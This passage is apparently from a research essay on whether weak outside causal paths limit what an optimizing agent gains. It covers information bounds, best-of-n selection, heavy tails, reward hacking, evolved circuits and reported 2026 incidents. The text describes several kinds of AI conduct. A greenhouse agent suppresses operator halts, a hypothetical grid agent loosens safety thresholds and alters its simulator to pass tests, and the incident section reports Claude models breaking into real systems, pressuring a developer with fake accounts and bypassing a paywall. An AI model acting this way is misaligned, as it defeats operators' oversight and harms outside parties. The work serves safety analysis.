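A small capacity, unlike a small default strength, does limit the gain. To see why, imagine that someone tosses a fair coin before each season. On heads, they put the outside variable in the agent's favourite setting, and on tails they leave it to its default behaviour. Let δ be the total variation distance between the scores' distributions in the two cases. Each of them lies δ/2 from their average. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that the KL divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. The score therefore carries at least 2 × (δ/2)² = δ²/2 nats of information about the coin. The path's capacity C cannot be smaller than that, so δ ≤ √(2C), and

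gain from controlling the variable ≤ range of scores × √(2C).

With a range of 100 points, a capacity of 0.0001 bits per season limits the gain to about 1.2 points. The limit scales with the square root of capacity, so reducing it to a tenth requires a hundredth of the capacity. If someone mistakenly used the switch's default strength of 0.00018 bits instead of its capacity, the formula would give a limit of about 1.6 points. But the true gain could be almost 100 points if the switch decided between the worst score and the best.

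Capacity must also be measured over the right period. One bit is enough to cancel a halt, so a channel that delivers one bit a year can be dangerous even though its capacity is only about 0.00000003 bits per second. Computer security researchers met this problem with covert channels, which are routes that can carry information though nobody designed them to. They traditionally judged these channels by capacity, but Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough and propose an additional "small message criterion". *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes between systems that fail only if information leaks fast enough and systems that fail if a small, fixed amount leaks. An agent that needs to send or suppress one halt signal poses the second problem.

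### Whether little information means little control

Another hope is that an agent that knows little about the outside world cannot do much with it. The best-known theorem on this subject comes from Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. It concerns a controller that acts on a system to make its final state less uncertain. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, whereas a closed-loop controller observes it first and chooses its action accordingly. Write X for the system's initial state and C for the controller's choice of action. With uncertainty measured as entropy, in bits, the theorem is

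entropy removed by closed-loop control ≤ most entropy that open-loop control can remove + I(X; C),

where I(X; C) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action. Each extra bit of entropy removed requires at least one bit of observation.

In their simplest example, the system is a single bit and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, flipping it without seeing it leaves it just as uncertain. A controller that can see the bit flips it only when it is 1, so the result is always 0 and observing one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty.

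Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, contains the idea that makes the proof work. For any particular action, the observation that led to it has already narrowed down the initial state. The closed-loop controller then acts like an open-loop controller that started with this narrower range of states, so it can remove no more entropy than the open-loop maximum. The observation accounts for the other term. The argument requires the open-loop maximum to be taken over every possible initial distribution, including ones much narrower than the real one.

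This is a weak safety argument. Pressing a stop button can take a machine from any of thousands of states to a single one, even if the person pressing it knows nothing about the machine's state. Under the theorem, this is open-loop control, which needs no observation. Low entropy is also not the same as success. A controller that killed every plant would leave no uncertainty about the crop, and Touchette and Lloyd say that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

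Simply replacing entropy with expected utility does not help. The open-loop term would then be the largest rise in utility that any action can produce from any initial state. No controller can do better than that, with or without information, so the mutual information would add nothing. Versions for goals that do work keep the initial distribution fixed. One measures how close the outcomes come to a target distribution, and it needs an extra correction term. For a score with a limited range there is a simpler version. Compare the agent with a blind copy that takes each action equally often but ignores what it observes. The two differ only in the connection between the initial state and the action, so by Pinsker's inequality

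agent's expected score ≤ blind copy's expected score + range × √(I/2),

with the mutual information I in nats. One bit of observation could then be worth up to 59 points on a scale of 100. That is not much of an exaggeration. An agent that scores 100 for calling a coin toss correctly and 0 otherwise averages 50 without looking and 100 after seeing one bit.

Much less than a bit can be enough to change an agent's behaviour towards its operators. Writing reports every day cost the greenhouse agent 2 points a season, more than it gained by preventing halts. Suppose it now learns that the operators always book a van before a season in which they halt it. It can write reports in those seasons only, which gives an expected score of

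0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 93 = 94.98.

The van bookings carry only about 0.08 bits per season on average, but an agent that uses them scores 0.78 points more by interfering than by leaving the operators alone. The cap of 0.8 on the gain still holds, but the 2-point loss no longer deters interference, because the agent now loses those points in only one season out of a hundred.

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization a single bit of observation could unlock. The forum post *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* answers that there is no limit. In its example, the world copies the rest of an agent's action to the agent's target if the first part matches a secret key. A short key can then control a target of any length, much as a bank password gives control of an account of any size.

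A commenter objected that a stolen key is useful only to someone who already knows a good deal. A thief with the 40-bit login of a rich player in an online game also needs to know how to play. The post agrees that an agent must know the rules of its world. In the post's model, writing those rules out in full always takes more bits than the agent controls, although regular rules can be compressed a great deal. If the agent doesn't know some of the rules, the part of the world it can rely on shrinks exponentially with time. These limits probably matter less to a more capable agent, which can learn more of the rules and so do more with the same key.

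Another commenter pointed out that most of the work goes into creating a switch. With a stop button, the engineers have already done that work by arranging the greenhouse so that one bit determines whether the score is 95 or 15. An agent that learns to suppress that bit benefits from their work.

### Finding an upper limit in practice

Physics sometimes sets a limit that does not depend on normal behaviour. Changes to the nearby road can at most keep all the dust off the greenhouse glass, which would gain the agent no more than 0.1 points. Similarly, suppose the greenhouse shares a 10-square-metre wall with a neighbour's, and each square metre lets through 0.3 watts per degree of temperature difference. If the neighbour's side can never be more than 40 degrees warmer, at most 120 watts can come through, however intelligent the agent is.

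Each of these limits covers a single mechanism. The road that brings dust could also bring a van full of lamps, and the neighbour could open a door in the wall. Energy limits are especially unreliable when a small signal controls a large source of power. A telephone call to the neighbour carries almost no energy, but it may persuade them to deliver a heater.

A second method is to set the outside variable to extreme values on purpose and measure the result. Janzing and colleagues note that observation alone cannot show how a mechanism responds to inputs that never occur, even if the causal diagram is known. Responses to rare inputs are nearly as hard to study this way. An observer would have to wait about 300,000 seasons for a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-100,000 override, whereas a tester who can trigger it needs one season.

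Tests on one variable at a time can still miss effects that depend on a combination, as with the lamp and its two switches. Janzing and colleagues point out that a set of arrows can have positive strength even if every arrow in it has zero strength. Twenty switches with two positions each have more than a million combinations, and a 40-bit password has more than a trillion possible values. A tester can't try them all, but an agent that works out the password needs only one attempt. Testers also have to run the domain under the plans a stronger agent would follow, and they may not be able to think of those plans.

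For software, a proof can cover every input, including inputs that have never occurred. Millen (1987) showed that formal models of information flow in computer systems find a flow exactly when the corresponding channel has a Shannon capacity above zero. A proof that no information flows from the outside variable to the score therefore establishes that the capacity is zero, so the limit on the gain is also zero. If there is some flow, however, we cannot determine the capacity's size from a yes-or-no result.

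Such a proof applies only to what the model of the machine describes. If the model leaves out how long each calculation takes or how warm the processor becomes, the proof does not cover leaks through timing or heat. Such omissions are a practical concern, because evolved circuits have exploited physical effects that their logical descriptions left out.

All these methods are limited to paths that someone has identified. Checking at the boundary of the domain leaves fewer paths to identify, because an influence cannot carry more information into the domain than the last link it passes through can carry. For example, a limit on everything that can arrive through the greenhouse's power cable covers the influence of every storm and power station at the other end, including those nobody has thought of, but it does not cover influences that enter by a route nobody knows about.

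One cap needs no list of paths at all. The agent cannot score more than the maximum, so all its outside paths together can never be worth more than

best possible score − sealed optimum = 100 − 94.2 = 5.8 points.

If the agent became a better gardener and undisturbed seasons scored 99, this would fall to 1.84 points. The cap comes from the scale of the goal and does not depend on the strength of any path. It is also too high to stop the agent from doing something that loses it only 1 point. The cap also requires 100 to be a real maximum, so it would fail as well if an unknown path let the agent make the computer record a score of 1,000.

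## How use of an outside path grows with optimization power

A cap limits what an agent could ever gain through an outside path, but an agent that considers only a few plans may gain much less. People who rely on outside paths being weak expect an agent to use them only after enormous selection among plans, while people who distrust this safeguard expect modest selection to be enough. Either side can be right, depending on how much outside effects vary between plans.

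### The best of n random plans

Suppose the greenhouse agent draws n plans at random from its base distribution and follows the one with the highest utility. Each plan's utility is

U = A + εB.

The inside part A is how well the plan looks after the plants. The outside part B is how strongly the plan affects something beyond the greenhouse, such as the operators' mood, in the direction that helps the crop. Here ε is the strength of the path from B to the score, whereas in the earlier cap it was a distance. With ε = 0.1, a typical difference in B changes the score a tenth as much as a typical difference in A.

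Suppose A and B are independent, so knowing one doesn't help you guess the other, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of plans then lie within 1 of the average, and about one in 740 lies above 3. If the growers' plans average 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, as before, one unit equals 5 points.

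The expected B of the chosen plan follows in three steps:

1. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. So U has a variance of 1 + ε² and a standard deviation of √(1 + ε²).
2. Write m for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is about 3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.86 for a million. The best U is then √(1 + ε²) × m on average.
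3. A high total comes partly from A and partly from εB, in proportion to their variances, 1 and ε². On average εB therefore supplies ε²/(1 + ε²) of the total, and dividing by ε gives B.

Multiplying these together gives

expected B of the chosen plan = ε/√(1 + ε²) × m.

| Plans drawn | Bits | m | Expected B, ε = 0.1 | Expected B, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
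| 1,000 | 10 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 1 million | 20 | 4.86 | 0.48 | 0.049 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 6.09 | 0.61 | 0.061 |

For large n, m is roughly √(2 ln n), so doubling the outside shift takes about four times as many bits, and matching the shift of a path ten times stronger takes roughly a hundred times as many. More exactly, 10 bits of selection with ε = 0.1 produce the same outside shift as about 760 bits with ε = 0.01, and 20 bits produce the same shift as about 1,700. Nobody could draw 2^760 plans, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This graded margin supports the people who rely on weak paths.

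The margin depends on how much the plans differ inside the greenhouse. If the standard deviation of A were only 0.01, equal to that of εB with the fainter path, the best of a million plans would have an expected B of 3.4 instead of 0.049. An agent that has nearly perfected its gardening is close to this case, so a designer should compare the strength of a path with the improvements still available inside the domain.

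The result also depends on A and B being independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the rule in step 3 to normal variables that tend to rise or fall together. If the two parts have variances a and b, and their covariance (a measure of how far they move together) is c, the first part supplies (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) of a high total. Suppose B is the water a plan draws from the village well, and A and B have a correlation of 0.5 because plans that use more water grow better crops. The best of a million plans then has an expected B of 2.43 even if ε is zero, and 2.47 if ε is 0.01. Almost all of the shift in B is a side effect of selecting for better crops, so weakening the path would barely reduce it.

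### When a few plans have enormous outside effects

Under a standard normal distribution, a value of 10 practically never occurs. Heavy-tailed quantities, such as financial returns, reach extreme values much more often. The effects of plans on people could also be heavy-tailed. Most plans would barely change the operators' opinions, while a few might persuade them to do almost anything.

Suppose the chance that B exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, a power law with exponent 2. B exceeds 10 for one plan in a hundred and 1,000 for one in a million. The largest B among n plans is typically about √n. With ε = 0.01 and a thousand plans, the largest outside part adds about 0.3 and the best inside part is 3.2, so the agent looks like an ordinary gardener. With a million plans, the largest outside part adds about 10 and the best inside part is 4.9. In about 98% of such searches, at least one plan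 gains more than 4.9 from its outside effect.

A path ten times fainter offers the same gain of 10 if the agent draws a hundred times as many plans, which takes only 6.6 more bits of optimization power. Almost none of the large safety margin found under the normal distribution remains.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies intermediate cases, in which the chance of exceeding x falls roughly like e^(−x^θ). A smaller θ means a heavier tail, and the largest of n draws grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). The table shows how many bits of selection a path ten times weaker would need to offer the same largest outside gain as the original path offers at 20 bits.

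| Chance that B exceeds x | Growth of the largest B | Bits needed with the fainter path |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | √(2 ln n) | about 1,700 |
| e^(−x) | ln n | about 200 |
| e^(−√x) | (ln n)² | about 65 |
| 1/x² | √n | about 27 |

A tenfold reduction in path strength can add well over a thousand bits to the safety margin or fewer than seven, depending on the distribution. Measurements of ordinary plans may not show which distribution applies, because the distributions differ most in their rarest values.

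The average amount of selection can be misleading, as with the KL limits described earlier. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that usually chooses at random but takes the best of n options with a probability proportional to 1/ln n. As n grows, the average information its choices carry about the options stays bounded, but if θ is below 1, the average value of what it chooses grows without bound. Ordinary best-of-n selection is easier to bound because, like a quantilizer, it limits how much more likely any one plan can become.

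### What happens to the work inside the domain

When the tail is heavy, a harder search also makes the agent look after the plants less well. With ε = 0.01 and the power law above, a plan with a total utility of 10 has an expected inside part of only about 0.3, while the best of a thousand plans would usually have an inside part of about 3. The harder search finds a plan with a higher score, but the agent chooses that plan almost entirely for its effect on the operators.

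Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this in their work on misleading rewards. They split a reward into true utility V and an error X, which correspond here to A and εB. They keep only the outcomes whose total reward exceeds a threshold, and raise that threshold indefinitely. If the two parts are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V falls back to its value without selection. If X has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit.

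They explain the difference by the "increasing returns to each bit of optimization" from a heavy tail. With the 1/x² power law, doubling B always takes two more bits, whether from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. With a normal distribution, each further unit takes more bits than the last. A high total then usually comes from moderately high values of both parts, in proportion to their variances, whereas with a heavy tail it usually comes from one extreme value.

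Kwa and colleagues assumed independence deliberately. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that earlier work had already covered conflicting goals, and that it was more interesting to show that things could go wrong even without a conflict. But the good outcome with light-tailed error also depends on independence. In one of their examples, V is normally distributed, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is within 1 of its average, and is zero otherwise. A very high total then almost always comes from a mediocre V and a large error, although neither tail is heavy. The greenhouse would be like this if only mediocre growing plans left time for dealing with the operators.

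The result can be even worse if the two parts conflict. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Further optimization of the measure does nothing for the true goal in the weak form and harms it in the strong form. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed example of the strong form, in which the error tends to be largest when the true goal is doing worst. Selection then drives the true goal to its minimum.

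### A limit on the score

Some of the heavy-tailed numbers are impossible in the greenhouse, because the score cannot exceed 100. An outside gain of 10 units, or 50 points, would raise an average plan's score from 70 to 120. Any limit on the score cuts off the tail of the gain, but how much that helps depends on where the limit is.

Limiting the whole score protects only weakly against use of the outside path. With a million plans and ε = 0.01, more than 90% of searches still include a plan whose outside effect would raise an average gardening score to 100. The best plan without outside help would score about 94, so the agent still chooses the outside path.

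Limiting what the path itself can add works much better. Suppose the operators' mood matters only through halts, so it can never add more than the stake of 0.8 points. Each unit of B is worth 0.05 points, so the gain stops growing once B reaches 16, which happens in one plan out of 256. The best of a million plans then has a B of at least 16 less than 1% of the time, only about twice as often as a random plan, so the heavy tail of B now makes very little difference to the agent's choice.

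Once B is above 16, a larger outside effect doesn't raise the agent's score, but it still makes a difference to everyone else. The agent has no reason to prefer a smaller effect, so it might send a friendly note or have the operators dismissed, for the same score. Under the power law, a quarter of the plans that reach the limit have a B above 32, and one in a hundred has a B above 160.

Limits can also distort a goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers clip its rewards to a fixed range, which leaves it no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. A different problem appears when many options score close to the limit. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) study language-model answers scored between 0 and 1, and use "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score near the maximum. They argue that always taking the highest-scoring answer works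 well when high scores are rare, but that more caution is needed when they are common. If most growing plans in the greenhouse scored 99.9, a tiny outside gain could decide which one the agent followed.

### Curves from over-optimized reward models

The closest measurements come from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then select answers it scores highly or train a language model to produce them. The reward model's errors raise an answer's score without improving the answer, much as an outside effect raises the crop's score without better gardening.

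Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of such selection. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that the gold model had ranked. They then selected answers by their proxy scores and recorded how the gold scores changed.

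They measured selection by the KL divergence from the original model, which for the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. That is 5.9 nats for a thousand answers and 10 nats for 60,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to a thousand answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more selection.

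The normal model, in which gains grow with the square root of the number of bits, fits the rising part but not the falling part. Gao and colleagues use the same variance rule as in step 3 above to show that independent, normally distributed errors would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ too much from those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues, whose tests suggested that reward models have light tails, suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the answers.

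When Gao and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning instead of selecting from samples, the best-fitting formula was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than sampling for a similar effect. They concluded that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing how much optimization different methods apply. An amount of selection that seems safe for one kind of search may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same path and the same number of nats.

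Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as a model chose from more answers. Accuracy kept improving when the selection rule subtracted points for unfamiliar answers.

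The most substantial revision concerns how much the selector knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They also prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that

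gain in gold score ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K is the divergence in nats, σ is the standard deviation of the gold score, and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond some point, further selection cannot help unless the selector also has more data. In the experiments, the best gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

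A similar limit would apply to a leak, because an agent cannot select for plans that please the operators until it has learned which ones do.

As selection increases, the true reward can change direction more than once. Suppose best-of-n selection draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and an answer is good only if its score is in the top half but not the top tenth, or in the top ten-thousandth. The chance of choosing a good answer is 40% with one draw, 56% with five, 1% with a hundred and almost 100% with a million. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem under which the true reward either moves steadily in one direction or has a single turning point, but the example shows that this cannot hold for every true reward. A greenhouse with several leaks might be just as irregular, so a steady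 trend over the first ten bits of selection is weak evidence about the next ten.

### Searching on purpose

Best-of-n selection finds an outside path only if one of the plans it samples happens to use it, whereas a planner can work backwards from the desired result.

Suppose the greenhouse agent could borrow the neighbour's lamps by taking five particular steps, such as finding a telephone number and arranging a delivery. If each step appears independently in one random plan out of a hundred, all five appear together in one plan out of ten billion. Blind selection needs about 33 bits to find such a plan. A planner that considers a hundred options for each step, one step at a time, looks at only 500 options, about as many as blind selection would examine with 9 bits. Planning this way requires the planner to recognize progress, such as knowing that the telephone number is useful before it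 has any lamps. It usually doesn't work for guessing a password, because the planner can't tell when a guess is half correct.

Kwa and colleagues' experiments show that a guided search can reach extremely improbable options and gain little from them. Random sampling is a poor way to explore extreme rewards, so they also used a method that repeatedly changes a text to raise its reward. In 1,000 rounds, it found a text that their language model would produce with a probability of about e^(−1,340). Finding that text by blind sampling would take about 1,930 bits, more than the 1,700 that seemed a safe margin for the fainter path. Yet the text's reward was only about 1.9 above the model's average.

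The comparison shows that a limit on bits can restrict either how improbable the result is or how much the agent searches. The planner that borrows the lamps considers only 500 options but applies about 33 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure, which depends on the improbability of the result. A quantilizer limits how much more likely a plan can become than it was under the base distribution, and this kind of limit still holds for a planner. But if designers limit only computing time or the number of options considered, the figures for blind selection may greatly understate what the agent can do.

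Deliberate search does not necessarily give outside effects a larger share of the agent's effort. In the normal model, if the effort needed to produce an effect matched its rarity among random plans, a planner would still choose a B of only ε times A. But an effect that is rare among random plans can take little effort to produce. For example, hardly any random growing plan includes a telephone call to the operators, but the call might take only a minute.

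*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar distinction between blind and informed choices. In its model, an agent that knows nothing about its environment is harmless, because bringing about an extreme outcome takes competence. An agent that knows its environment and fully optimizes a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause a catastrophe, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, which makes the designers' task harder than it would usually be.

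One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns rewards for preventing outages. Random changes to the code would probably never pass review. A capable agent might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It could loosen the thresholds and then alter the simulator so that the software still passed its tests. Marklund and colleagues also prove that some imperfect objectives are useful if the agent optimizes them only to a limited degree.

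Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold for more capable models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They did not think their own models were powerful enough to do this.

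## Evidence from evolved hardware and trained AI systems

The equations in the calculations so far explicitly include the leak. From the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex ran searches on physical electronics, where the leaks arose from the materials and nobody had listed them in advance.

### A circuit that relied on unconnected parts

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with circuits that software can rearrange. The chip consists of small cells that each compute a simple logical function and pass signals to their four neighbours. Thompson wanted a circuit on a 10 × 10 corner of the chip that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this impossible. It was difficult because the circuit had no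 clock or outside components, and its cells react about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated selection and random change. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing a circuit. It loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining strings, favoring high scorers, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

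None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By about generation 4,100 the best circuit had no visible faults, and the search continued to generation 5,000 without further change. The full run involved about 250,000 trials and took two to three weeks on an ordinary desktop computer. Drawing 250,000 circuits at random and keeping the best would count as about 18 bits of optimization. The final circuit is probably much rarer than one in 250,000 among random circuits, since evolution assembled it from many small improvements, but the search was modest and the program had no information about the chip's physics.

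To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first traced every wired route to the output and removed the cells that had none. In a second test, which ignored the wiring, a program fixed one cell after another at a constant value and left it fixed if the circuit still worked as well. Only 32 cells mattered, and several of them had no wired route to the output. Fixing one of these badly damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell received the result of its function. Thompson suspected that such cells acted through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later work suggested that they slightly change the delays of signals passing nearby.

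Anyone who drew the causal diagram from the chip's wiring would have left these paths out. The automatic test that revealed them also missed some weak influences. Fixing any one of certain unwired cells made no measurable difference, but fixing all of them together clearly did. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the occasional faults. A designer who tested leaks one by one and dismissed each that fell below the noise would have missed their combined effect, as the automatic test did.

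The experiment shows that the finished circuit depended on faint paths, but not that it benefited from them. The other cells had evolved alongside the unwired ones and may have just adjusted to their presence. A chip with better-isolated cells might have produced an equally good circuit. A circuit that depended on local physics was also easy to replace. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

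### An oscillator that became a radio

A second experiment gives clearer evidence of gain. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a board Layzell built, on which software could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. He used a genetic algorithm to search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. Engineers normally set such a frequency with a capacitor, but the board had none.

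Preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation made no progress, because ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and gave extra reward for a steady frequency close to the target. Ten of twenty runs then produced real oscillators within 1% of 25 kHz.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and these waves happened to be steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The copper tracks of the board served as an aerial, connected through an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Such an input is extremely sensitive, and many of these circuits even responded to a hand held close to them.

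The computers' radio waves reached every circuit on the board, and they would have made almost no difference to an ordinary amplifier with an ordinary input. Selection produced circuits in which they made a large difference. An engineer who measured the effect of radio waves on typical first-generation circuits would have recorded a very small ε, which would have been too low for the circuits that selection later produced. The radio is a physical example of a plan that makes the domain more sensitive to the outside, and the cap on the stake has to cover such plans too.

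Other circuits depended on nearby equipment in equally unlikely ways. Bird and Layzell report that some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because they had been using it as a connection to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. After the software set up the circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, so it had depended on some temporary condition such as a stored charge.

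In both experiments the search used influences that reached the circuit from outside, but no circuit changed anything outside for its own benefit. The radio, for example, did not make the computers transmit. It resembles the greenhouse plan that makes better use of the weather, whereas an agent that prevents halts has to change what the operators do. The cases are also a selected sample, because researchers are more likely to write about strange circuits than ordinary ones. They show that a search with modest resources and no understanding can use a path its designers would have dismissed, but not how the faintest usable path changes as the search gets stronger.

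### Larger models and flawed rewards

Layzell's reward was flawed as well as leaky, because it rewarded noise. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and an Atari game. They trained each agent on one of nine flawed rewards, then measured how well it did on the intended reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network; the largest was between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

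In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. In one example, which involved cars joining a motorway, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting, but the average journey became longer because the waiting cars never arrived.

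Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted the change. It resembles the greenhouse agent's abrupt change of behaviour when its reports become slightly cheaper, although the experiments do not show whether the smaller networks had failed to find the trick or could not carry it out. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. On at least one task, each method they tested was either little better than guessing or worse than guessing.

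In one of the four harmless cases, a version of the Atari game, the reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was a high score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more, so the flaw in the reward did no damage. Some agents, however, found a bug that left the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game continued, which earned them a high reward for doing nothing.

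The flaw closest to a weak leak is a reward that includes the right considerations but gives one too little weight. Larger networks lowered the true reward in one of the four cases of this kind, in three of the four where the reward replaced one consideration with another or left one out, and in the single case where the reward covered only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to establish that partial errors are safer than outright substitutions, as these counts might suggest. The result can also depend on how the agent is made more capable. In the Atari game, where the reward underweighted smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

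The main limitation is that Pan and colleagues tested each flaw at only one strength. They found that more capable systems often exploit a flaw more when it is already large enough to matter, but they did not test whether greater capability also leads systems to exploit smaller flaws.

### Incidents with AI agents in 2026

Language models now act as agents on real computer systems, and their developers have published many cases in which the models did something nobody intended. In these cases, the agent may have used a causal path so weak that the designers had reason to dismiss it, an open path that nobody had noticed, or a well-known path that it was not supposed to take. Only the first kind of case bears directly on whether stronger optimizers exploit ever weaker leaks.

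Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the clearest examples of an unnoticed open path. An outside partner had built tests of the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online, and in four incidents it broke into real systems belonging to other organizations.

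A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of tests that had also been online, and the fourth incident was found in those tests in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no other incident as serious.

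The aim in these tests was about as narrow as a local goal. According to Anthropic, the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercise, and in some cases they tried to end the task. They did not coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. The narrow aim gave no protection once a path out of the test existed. Mistaken belief explains only part of this, because when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm.

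However, an internet connection is a strong path rather than a faint one. The configuration error was rare, but the models did not cause it, and wherever it occurred they had ordinary network access. The incidents therefore show what happens when designers wrongly believe that a domain is sealed, but not how small an opening a model would use.

A closer test is whether models break through a boundary that is working as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on automated checks of recent tests run inside the company's own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. Models used various configuration errors, but the checks found no case of a model exploiting a flaw in the sandbox to get out. This is some evidence against the use of faint paths, but the models may have been unable to find a flaw or had nothing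 to gain from one, or the checks may have missed something, as the first search for the online tests did.

Other incidents mainly involve overstepping. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet available. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code. The testers had not expected the model to use its internet access in these ways.

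Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases with minimal real-world effects. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* explains that in one of the data cases, which involved vote counts from the US state of Georgia, Claude requested a token that let it query a dashboard whose data normally costs money. The use of link shorteners comes closest to a route that designers had failed to foresee, but they are a common public service and a model does not need to search hard to think of one.

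### More capable models do not always overstep more

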